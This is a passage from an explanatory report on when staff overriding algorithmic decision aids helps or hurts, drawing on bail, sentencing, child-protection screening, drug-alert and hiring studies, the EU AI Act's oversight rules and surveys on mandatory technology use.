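Staff who depart from advice may know something the aid doesn't, or they may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose an aid that chooses between two options is right in 80 cases out of 100, and staff override it in 20. If they pick those 20 at random, they reverse about 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and accuracy falls to 68%. If 12 of the 20 were the aid's mistakes, accuracy rises to 84%. In general,

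change in correct decisions = overrides × (share where the aid was wrong − share where it was right)

Staff who override the aid raise accuracy only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases they override, which is hard to achieve when the aid is usually right.

When missing a child at risk is worse than making an unnecessary visit, a simple count of mistaken overrides would underrate good caseworkers. A caseworker who rightly orders a visit whenever the risk of harm is above 20% will overrule many of the aid's all-clears that turn out to be correct.

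Researchers also often see only half of the outcomes, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky has scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. In 2011 the tool was a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant had previously failed to appear in court. Total scores ranged from 0 to 24 and corresponded to low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24) risk. An officer described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge set bail within a few minutes.

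Officers did not have to mention the risk level during the call until a new law required it in June 2011. The law also recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason, which could be as brief as "flight risk."

Megan Stevenson studied the law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges' bail decisions changed markedly, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and over time judges returned to their earlier practices. Missed court dates and offences by released defendants also increased.

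Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied the same law using about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. About 90% of defendants qualified for the lenient recommendation, but before the law judges had granted release without money bail in 32% of cases. Among defendants who qualified, the law increased lenient decisions by about half. If the rate for this group started near 32%, it rose to about 48%, so judges still departed from the recommendation in roughly half of the cases it covered.

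The law required judges to hear the risk level and also gave them a recommendation. To separate the two effects, Albright looked at the border between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation stays the same. A jump in bail decisions at that border shows that judges are reacting to the level. From the jumps before and after the law, Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases when doing so was optional, so the duty to hear it could have given them new information in only about a fifth of cases. The recommendation alone increased lenient bail by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off for high risk.

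Albright also looked at people accused of misdemeanours who had none of the listed risk factors. Judges could already see that these defendants were low-risk, so the risk level added no new information, yet lenient bail became about 15 percentage points more common.

In Kentucky, the same score influenced judges more once a recommendation came with it, even though judges needed only a few words to reject the recommendation. The framing experiments did not compare a bare score with an explicit recommendation. Albright attributes the Kentucky result to the recommendation shielding judges from blame if a released defendant offends. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because it came from the legislature, which would explain the results equally well. A recommendation from a software supplier might carry less weight.

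### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia gives judges a score that estimates a convicted person's chance of reoffending, and judges keep their discretion over the sentence. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, describe the hope that such tools will standardise decisions and reserve prison for the most dangerous offenders, but the result depends on how judges use them.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the scores, but detected no improvement in public safety or fall in incarceration. In the 2019 version, they reported that people with higher scores got longer sentences and people with lower scores got shorter ones. They also found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, as in Kentucky. *Judging Risk*, which combined Virginia's sentencing data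 with a survey of judges, found that judges varied widely in how they used the scores and were divided in their opinions of them.

Judges often departed from the scores by being lenient to young defendants, who tend to score high because young people reoffend more. These departures reduced the tool's effect on crime but were not necessarily mistakes, because a judge may agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that youth makes the offender less culpable. Stevenson and Doleac interpret such patterns as a sign that judges had aims other than preventing crime. An organisation that counts every departure as an error assumes that only the aid's goal matters.

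Judges' overrides look worse where the goal is agreed. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges often overrode the algorithm for both low- and high-risk defendants. They estimated that 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of that 90% were no more accurate than if they had overridden at random. The other 10% did at least as well as the algorithm.

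These estimates depend on assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and on the view that bail should only prevent missed court dates and new offences. If the estimates are right, giving every judge the same freedom to depart from the aid makes decisions less accurate than they could be. A court could in principle give more freedom to judges whose overrides have worked well, but it would need many cases to tell skill from luck.

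### The Allegheny screening tool

The child-protection hotline used as an example throughout has a real counterpart in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has used a risk score since August 2016. The county's page on the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it as the first of its kind in child welfare. Call workers see a score from 1 to 20 based on the family's administrative records. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home is in the top three of the 20 bands, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". The worker must then send an investigator unless a supervisor approves a different decision, so the rule for these families is a form of required following.

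*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined what workers did when a software fault made the score wrong. For part of the period, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some facts about a family, so workers saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. The researchers later calculated the correct scores. They compared decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool was in use, with later decisions up to December 2017, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate.

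| Referrals | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct score would have triggered the mandatory label, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score should have triggered the label, after the tool | 71% |
| Screen showed the label | 66% |
| Screen showed the label by mistake | 57% |

Workers and their supervisors set aside the "mandatory" label in 34% of cases overall and in 43% of cases where the label was a mistake, although none of them knew about the fault. They also noticed families whose scores were too low. When the score shown was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of families whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the families investigated, more than half of those with a higher correct score went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others, so investigators also thought these families needed help.

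De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can catch an algorithm's errors. These workers had a good chance to do so because they heard the call and could look up the same records without the fault. They had also learned to judge cases before there was a score, so newer staff might do less well. But a worker who ignored the score and simply read the file would also have investigated more of the families whose risk it understated, without realising that the score was wrong.

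The label may still have led to unnecessary investigations. Workers investigated 57% of the wrongly labelled families, compared with about 45% of all referrals. Some of that gap probably reflects real risk, since families whose scores were slightly too high may still have been at higher risk than most.

It is doubtful that the label itself caused the rise from 58% to 71%. Among families who should have had the label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Working with the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general. A before-and-after comparison also cannot rule out that something else in the office changed when the tool arrived.

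Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) found no evidence that the tool made individual screeners more consistent. But only 11 screeners had handled enough calls both before and after the tool's introduction, so the evaluation could have detected only very large changes.

Staff can also override an aid more often for some groups than for others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Albright, which found that Kentucky's judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such difference in how closely workers followed the mandatory rule. Rittenhouse (2026) found that Allegheny's tool reduced racial disparities in decisions to investigate and in removals from home.

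Researchers can test whether a default helps by comparing children just above its threshold with children just below it. The two groups are almost equally at risk, but the default favours investigation only for those above. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* used this method and found that children just above such a threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive care in the following two months. Following the default therefore seems to have helped where it changed the decision. The result applies to children near the threshold, and it does not show whether workers were wrong when they overrode the default.

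### A randomised trial of an optional score

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar score in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The team could look up each child's score, from 1 to 20, for a random half of families, while the software showed no score for the rest. The trial covered 4,681 children.

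Managers encouraged teams to look at the score but did not require it, and teams faced no consequences for ignoring it. Teams wrote the score down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. This was far more often than the emergency-room physicians used their optional formula, probably because one person could quickly look up the score and read it to the group.

Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records, so unlike a court, they could see what happened to every child, whether or not anyone investigated. Their main measure was an index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect.

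| Outcome per child | Without the score | Change with the score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of harm (standard deviations) | 0 | −0.050 | .046 |
| Admissions with an injury | 0.166 | −0.034 (−21%) | .068 |
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −0.069 (−13%) | .112 |
| Visits linked to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −0.034 (−44%) | .063 |
| Among the 1% with the highest harm | 1.5% | −0.9 points (−60%) | .004 |

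All six kinds of visit became less common, though none of the changes was significant at the .05 level. The fall in extreme harm is the clearest result, but the researchers had not planned that test. The number of children re-reported to the agency did not fall significantly. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the score helped, but weaker evidence of how much.

Teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they could see the score, and seeing it did not make them investigate high-scoring children more often. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. The children they decided not to investigate suffered less harm afterwards than the equivalent children in the group without scores (by 0.06 standard deviations, p < .10). Investigators also found injuries about five percentage points more often in the families they visited.

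The explanation may be that workers used the score as a quick summary of a family's past and put the effort they saved into information only they had. Without the score, they had to piece that history together from the agency's records. The score took no account of the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. When workers had the score, their notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether something had changed. The benefit was also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. The notes vary greatly in quality, however, so they give only a rough picture of what the teams discussed.

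A high score also doesn't mean that a visit will help. About 30% of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, and another investigation might achieve little. A worker who decides against a second one may accept that the child is in danger but doubt that it would help.

Grimon and Mills then asked whether a mandatory threshold would have done better. When teams could not see the score, children who scored 20 but were not investigated went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. A rule requiring investigations might have prevented some of that harm. When teams could see the score, the figure was only 0.1, so they had already found most of the children the rule was meant to catch. The difference between the groups has a p-value of .070, so this is a reasonable argument against a mandate in that county, but not proof.

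They also estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had made every decision. They used it to rank the children in the group without scores, selected the riskiest 30% for investigation, and made assumptions that favoured the algorithm. For instance, they assumed that if workers had investigated a child whom the algorithm would not have selected, that child would have been no worse off without a visit. Even so, the algorithm alone did no better than teams with the score, unless an investigation had an implausibly large benefit. The two results were statistically indistinguishable, but the algorithm would probably have done worse in reality because the assumptions favoured it.

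No group in the trial had to look at the score, so the results do not show the effect of requiring consultation. They suggest that any gain from requiring it would be limited. If the benefit came entirely from the 73% of cases in which teams recorded the score, it was about 0.07 standard deviations per case (0.05 ÷ 0.73). Requiring teams to look at the score in the other 27% would then raise the overall benefit from 0.05 to at most 0.07, if the teams that had skipped the score gained as much from it as the others.

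These results contrast sharply with those on bail, but the studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues judged each override against the algorithm's own goal, while Grimon and Mills measured the health of all the children. The workers also had more to add than the judges, because they knew what the score left out, discussed each case as a team, and often spent several minutes or more on it.

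### Hospital alerts that block an order

Prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. Some warnings appear beside the order, some make the doctor click a response before continuing, and some block the order almost completely. Demanding a response resembles requiring doctors to consult an aid, while blocking the order is closer to requiring them to follow it.

Brian Strom and colleagues compared these designs in two randomised trials, both published in 2010. One tested alerts about prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with common anti-inflammatory painkillers, a combination that can cause bleeding. Some clinicians got the software's standard passive alert, while others got an alert they had to answer. Clinicians abandoned the order after 28% of the passive alerts and 25% of those that required an answer. Requiring an answer had no detectable benefit, as one would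 expect if clinicians were clicking through the alert to finish the order.

The other trial tested a nearly complete block on prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to work with or without the block. Clinicians with the block gave up the order in 57% of cases (111 of 194), while those without it did so in 14% of cases (20 of 148). But four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately got it late, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

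Four delays in 194 blocked orders is about one in fifty. Whether that is too many depends on how many serious bleeds the block prevented, which the trial could not show because it ended early. Most of the abandoned orders were probably safe to abandon, but the trial does show that making departures difficult also stops some doctors who know that their patient is an exception. A dismissible alert would have let those doctors go ahead, along with many others who were ignoring the warning.

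Alerts can still help despite this problem. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, and most of those that followed patients also reported better outcomes. Besides the Philadelphia delays, the review mentions a rise in surgical infections after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. The alert's advice may have been the problem there, in which case better compliance would have made things worse.

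Doctors who get too many alerts may override important ones along with trivial ones, as Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) point out in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*. Their hospital in Japan made doctors enter a password to override an alert, which takes slightly more effort than a click but still lets them proceed. A password requirement is most useful when it applies to few alerts, because doctors who must type a password for every warning soon do it as automatically as they would click.

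Blocking is easiest to justify where the aid is almost always right, a mistake would have severe consequences, and a delay does little harm. Even then, a doctor who urgently needs an exception needs a way to get an immediate answer, for example from an on-call pharmacist.

### Managers who overrule a job test

Recruiters often say they can sense things about an applicant that a test misses. Hoffman, Kahn and Li examined this claim in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), using records from 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green (most promising), yellow or red (least promising). Managers saw the ratings but could hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available, which the researchers called an exception.

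People in these jobs often left within a few months, and replacing them was expensive, so the main outcome was how long they stayed. Introducing the test increased the time hires stayed by about 15%. Managers who made more exceptions had hires who left sooner, even when the researchers compared managers with similar sets of applicants. If the exceptions had reflected real insight, these hires should have stayed at least as long as those of other managers.

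Managers who made many exceptions may have faced local conditions that made all workers leave sooner, so the researchers also compared applicants at the same workplace. Green applicants who were passed over but hired there later tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. That is hard to explain if the manager had spotted something the test missed.

As with Virginia's judges, managers might have had another goal, such as hiring people who worked faster even if they left sooner, but Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence of this trade-off in the output data they had. The result supports limiting exceptions for high-turnover jobs where success is easy to measure. It is weak evidence for doing so when hiring a surgeon or a head teacher, because a test may capture less of what matters and a manager may learn more from an interview.

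The test was also a simple questionnaire, and managers could see only a colour. An AI that writes a persuasive assessment of each candidate could change which recommendations managers overrule. In the chatbot experiment on investment funds, bad advice backed by arguments misled many people who would have chosen well on their own.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes the ability to override an AI a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in recruitment and some used by courts. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not name child protection. Under Article 14, providers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

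- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

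These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

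Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do, and an employer can leave that ability intact while discouraging its use. If a recruiter may reject the AI's ranking but must defend every rejection to a manager, the software still meets the design requirement. Another part of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary training and authority, which may limit such pressure. It is less clear whether the Act would allow a default that only a supervisor can override, like Allegheny's, since an agency could argue that the supervisor is the overseer.

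The Act also rests on the assumption that an overseer who can override an AI will tend to correct its errors. Allegheny's call workers had the records and experience to do so, but most of the bail judges and hiring managers made decisions worse when they overrode the aid. To find out which group its own staff resemble, an organisation will have to record every override and the reason for it, and later check how the case turned out.

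## Surveys of people whose employers require a system

An agency's records can show how often caseworkers overruled a score, but researchers have to ask them whether they resented having to look at it. Information systems researchers have surveyed employees about new software since the 1980s, often using the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989. In this model, people intend to use a system if they think it will help them do their job (usefulness) and be easy to operate (ease of use), and they then act on that intention.

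The model suits people who can choose not to use a system, and most early tests of it took place where use was voluntary. Much of this research also concerns ordinary office software, so it applies only indirectly to risk scores and chatbots.

### How free people feel

Perceived voluntariness is how free a person feels to use or not use a system, whatever the formal rule. Vehring, Riemer and Klein's *Don't Pressure Me!* (2011) contrasts it with "espoused voluntariness", management's claim that people are free to choose. They studied a German financial company that introduced a messaging program. The program also showed who was available, so an employer could have used it to monitor staff, and the company needed its works council's agreement. Management let each employee decide whether to use the program.

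People can have less of that freedom in practice than the rules give them. Vehring and colleagues count pressure from coworkers as well as from managers, and a messaging program is of little use unless coworkers use it too. A caseworker may be allowed to leave a score closed but feel obliged to open it because the team discusses the scores every morning. People can also feel freer than the rules allow, which may be why so many of MedTech's staff ignored its quota.

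Vehring and colleagues conclude that voluntary use helped the German company introduce the program but might later stop it from spreading to everyone. They interviewed 13 employees in one department, only one of whom was not using the program, so the interviews provide little evidence about why people declined.

Tsai, Compeau and Meister (2017) review this research in *Voluntary Use of Information Technology*. They distinguish "realizable" voluntariness, which they think earlier studies neglected, from the freedom an organisation intends and the freedom people perceive. For example, an agency might sincerely tell caseworkers that a score is optional, and the caseworkers might believe it, but they would have no real choice if the family's history appeared only on the same screen as the score.

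Findings differ on whether people use a system more when they feel free to choose. Vehring and colleagues cite Agarwal and Prasad (1997), who found that people with a choice were less likely to adopt a system, and Van Slyke and colleagues (2010), who found the opposite. *Promoting voluntary use behavior of learning management systems among tutors* describes a 2011 study by Pynoo and colleagues in which students who felt that their use of a course website was voluntary liked it better and used it more. But liking the website may have made its use feel voluntary. To rule this out, researchers would have to make the website required for some students and optional for others.

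### Other people's expectations

Requiring people to use a system might also change why they intend to use it. Hartwick and Barki (1994), in *Explaining the role of user participation in information system use*, surveyed employees before and after their organisations developed new systems. According to lecture notes by Kaasbøll (2005), they approached 1,059 prospective users in Canada, and 105 gave usable answers both times. They then compared 62 people who had to use their system with 58 who could choose whether to.

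Among the required users, believing that others expected them to use the system mattered, but having helped to develop it made no detectable difference to their use. Among the voluntary users, those who had taken responsibility during development used the system more. But with about 60 people in each group, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant, so Hartwick and Barki could easily have missed a modest benefit of involving required users in development.

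Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, followed 215 employees at four organisations. At two of them, 119 people could choose whether to use the new system (an online meeting program or a database of product standards). At the other two, 96 people had to use theirs (a program for evaluating bank accounts or a bookkeeping system). Everyone answered a questionnaire after training and again one month and three months after the system was introduced.

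The researchers compared eight theories of why people accept technology. The table shows results for a version of the technology acceptance model that adds other people's expectations. A coefficient of 0.55 means that people who rated a system one standard deviation higher on usefulness tended to score 0.55 standard deviations higher on intention to use it, if the other factors were equal.

| Predictor of intention | Use was | After training | 1 month | 3 months |
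|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Optional | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Usefulness | Required | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Ease of use | Optional | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Ease of use | Required | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Others' expectations | Optional | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Others' expectations | Required | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Other people's expectations predicted intention to use the system only where use was required, and only early on. In five of the other theories, this or a similar measure of social pressure still predicted intention among required users at one month (coefficients of 0.21 to 0.27), but none of these measures did at three months. Venkatesh and colleagues explain that people comply with those who can reward or punish them, especially while they have little experience of their own. If so, a manager's enthusiasm for a compulsory score will influence caseworkers for a few weeks,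 and then they will judge the score mainly by whether it helps them.

The difference between the settings is less certain than it appears in the table. The gap after training, between 0.20 and 0.02, was only about 1.6 times its standard error as calculated from the published figures. The gap became clearly significant when the researchers combined all three questionnaires, but this counts each person three times. They report that separate tests for each period confirmed the pattern.

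The required and optional systems were also different products in different organisations. Bookkeeping and online meeting systems differ in many ways besides whether people can refuse to use them, and any of these differences could affect how much colleagues' opinions matter.

The study also cannot separate the effect of the formal rule from the effect of feeling free to choose, because the two coincided almost perfectly. On a seven-point scale of perceived voluntariness, people with a choice averaged 6.5 and people without one averaged 1.5, with very little variation within each group. The rule and the feeling can differ at companies where managers call a tool optional and then ask why someone isn't using it.

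Brown, Massey and colleagues (2002) also found that the usual model changes when people have no choice. In *Do I really have to?*, they tested it at a bank that required staff to use a new system, and the model's factors were related differently from what research on voluntary use had led them to expect.

Wu and Lederer's *A Meta-Analysis of the Role of Environment-Based Voluntariness in Information Technology Acceptance* (2009) combined 71 studies and found that the links from usefulness and ease of use to intention depended on how voluntary the setting was. Wu and Lederer expected the same for the links to actual use but did not find it, which they suggest may be because there were too few studies or because the studies measured use badly. The evidence that requirements change why people use a system is therefore stronger for stated intentions than for actual use.

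### What to measure when everyone has to use the system

If a company requires everyone to use a system, an employee who hates it and one who loves it may both open it every day, so use no longer shows whether they accept it. *Understanding technology acceptance in a mandatory environment*, a literature review, makes the same point about intention, since employees can sincerely intend to use something they dislike. A quota makes use an even less reliable measure of acceptance by encouraging people to pad their use, as MedTech's records showed.

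How much people use a required system may still be informative. Venkatesh and colleagues had computer logs of how long each person used the system, and intention predicted later use about as well where use was required (coefficients of 0.56 to 0.61) as where it was optional (0.58 to 0.61). People who had to use a system evidently still differed in how much they expected to use it. The average intention across all 215 people was about 4 out of 7, and answers varied too little for all the required users to have answered 7.

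Those differences do not necessarily reflect enthusiasm, though. An accountant with more books to keep will expect to use a bookkeeping system more and will spend longer on it. An accountant who finds the system confusing will also spend longer on it. Researchers cannot tell from a log of hours whether the cause is a heavy workload, a clumsy program or real interest.

Researchers can measure attitudes instead. *Technology acceptance*, a meta-analysis, reports that most studies of the model had neglected attitude in favour of intention and self-reported use, and questions whether this makes sense where people have no choice. *Organisational influences on attitudes in mandatory system use environments* followed staff at a group of banks as the banks introduced a compulsory system. Staff attitudes depended partly on how committed top management seemed and on whether staff thought the organisation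 would benefit. This fits the prediction that staff judge a compulsory aid partly by their opinion of the management that imposed it.

In *User adoption of mandatory enterprise technology*, a study set in Africa, stockbrokers came to view a compulsory system more negatively over time. An employer that surveys staff only right after training could miss such a decline.

Whether people take a decision aid's advice is often the most useful thing to measure. In *Persuasive Decision Support*, Parkes (2012) points out that an organisation can require people to use an aid but usually cannot require them to rely on it. In Parkes's experiment, 70 accounting and finance students read about a struggling company and decided whether to close it or let it keep trading. They then had to use a decision aid and decide again. Because all of them used it, Parkes measured reliance with six questions, such as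 whether they had followed its recommendations. Students reported relying on the aid more when it suggested what to do.

People may not know how much an aid influenced them, or may prefer not to say. The students' two decisions provide a check on their answers, because they show whether someone who reports following the advice changed their mind or already agreed with it. Employers can check survey answers in the same way if they record staff's judgements before showing them the advice, but they still need to ask about satisfaction separately.

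### Employees required or urged to use AI

Some employers require staff to attend AI training, use a set number of tokens or log a certain amount of time on AI platforms, according to Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post article.

The article cites a survey report from the polling company Gallup and Jobs for the Future, a work and education nonprofit, in which more than half of employees said they had less say than they wanted in the adoption of new technology at work. This is a sign of low control, but it covers new technology in general, and people can also want more say over optional tools.

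Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford University, whom the article quotes, co-wrote a report on what happens after employers make AI tools compulsory. It found that productivity may rise at first, but employees later tend to feel devalued and disengaged, and then find ways to meet the requirement without thinking. That would be token consultation, caused by weariness with the rule as well as the effort of using the tool.

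Fear of losing their jobs, as well as the rule, may cause such feelings. The article also cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which a third of the organisations surveyed expected AI-related staff cuts within a year. Employees who think an AI is there to replace them may become discouraged whether or not they have to use it. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare required and voluntary users who feel equally secure in their jobs.

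In an interview for *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over* (Dunham, 2026), Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang of Harvard Business School argue that people go along with AI in public but avoid it in private because it threatens their sense of competence. They call this pretended use "symbolic adoption". They give the example of a recruiter who keeps their job but begins to wonder what their expertise is for once an AI system draws up the shortlist, conducts the first round of evaluation and recommends whom to advance.

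This resembles the self-threat that Harari and Amir measured, which was small when the unrequested help came from software. But their participants imagined getting help with a single presentation, and losing most of one's job to an AI could be far more threatening.

One of Narayandas's own examples suggests that such reactions can be economic decisions, although he says they are not. Salespeople refused to enter data into early sales software because they feared it would expose how they won deals. People whose value to a firm lies in private knowledge have a good financial reason to keep it private, and reassuring them about their competence would not remove that reason.

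Dunham also reports that almost one employee in three does something to undermine their employer's AI plans, but attributes the figure only to "a recent report". The figure is a poor guide to how common pretended use is, because it depends heavily on which behaviours the questionnaire lists, and entering false data is very different from quietly declining to use a tool. It also matters who paid for the survey, since a company that sells AI or advice about AI may benefit from making resistance look widespread.

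Employees may also hide pretended use from a survey if they suspect that their employer will see the answers. Researchers can protect them with a technique called randomised response. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what an individual "yes" means, but

share who pretend = 2 × (share answering "yes") − 1

If 60% answer "yes", about 20% pretend. The coin tosses add noise, so the survey needs more participants than one that asks directly.

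### Trust and intention in a single questionnaire

*Psychological determinants of trust and reliance on automated decision-support systems* (Rehman, 2026) surveyed 345 university-educated adults who regularly used such systems. They rated a system's accuracy, speed and ease of use, their trust in it, and their intention to rely on it. Trust strongly predicted intended reliance (coefficient 0.71). Rehman describes trust as the mechanism that turns people's opinions of a system into reliance.

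The coefficient cannot show that trust comes before reliance. In Rehman's main model, trust is the only direct predictor of intended reliance, so the standardised coefficient of 0.71 equals the correlation between the two and would be the same if reliance were used to predict trust. People who already depend on a system may come to trust it because nothing has gone wrong, or may say they trust it to avoid feeling foolish. General enthusiasm for technology could also raise both ratings. Rehman accepts that a survey at one point in time limits conclusions about cause.

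The ratings of trust and intended reliance may also measure nearly the same thing. A standard check of whether they are distinct gave 0.84, just under the limit of 0.85 that Rehman used. Answering all the questions in one sitting can also strengthen the correlation between ratings. *Effect of Perceived Ease of Use and Usefulness on UX* (2023) makes this point about Davis's early studies, in which usefulness correlated at 0.85 with people's predictions of their own future use. Rehman tested for distortion from the shared questionnaire and found little sign of it, but these tests do not show whether trust leads to intended reliance or the reverse.

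Rehman did not measure whether respondents had to use their system, and a requirement would change what their answers mean. Suppose that, among people with a choice, those with low trust rate their intention to rely on a system at 2 out of 5 and those with high trust rate it at 4. People with no choice might all answer 4 because they expect to have to use the system whatever they think of it. If half of the people at each level of trust have no choice, the average gap between high and low trust shrinks from two points to one without any change in trust.

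Stated intentions also only partly predict behaviour. In Venkatesh and colleagues' study, a model based on intention and people's sense of control over their use accounted for 35% to 39% of the variation in logged use. Logged use meant time spent on a system, and someone can spend an hour with a decision aid without accepting any of its advice. Among the Army pilots, trust ratings did not predict how much they used the automation.

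An employer could learn more by asking staff how much they trust the system before a requirement begins and again some months later, and by recording how often its advice changes their decisions in between. Rehman's account would be more convincing if early trust predicted later changes in reliance but early reliance did not predict later changes in trust. Introducing the requirement in randomly chosen offices first would also show whether the rule had changed trust or reliance.
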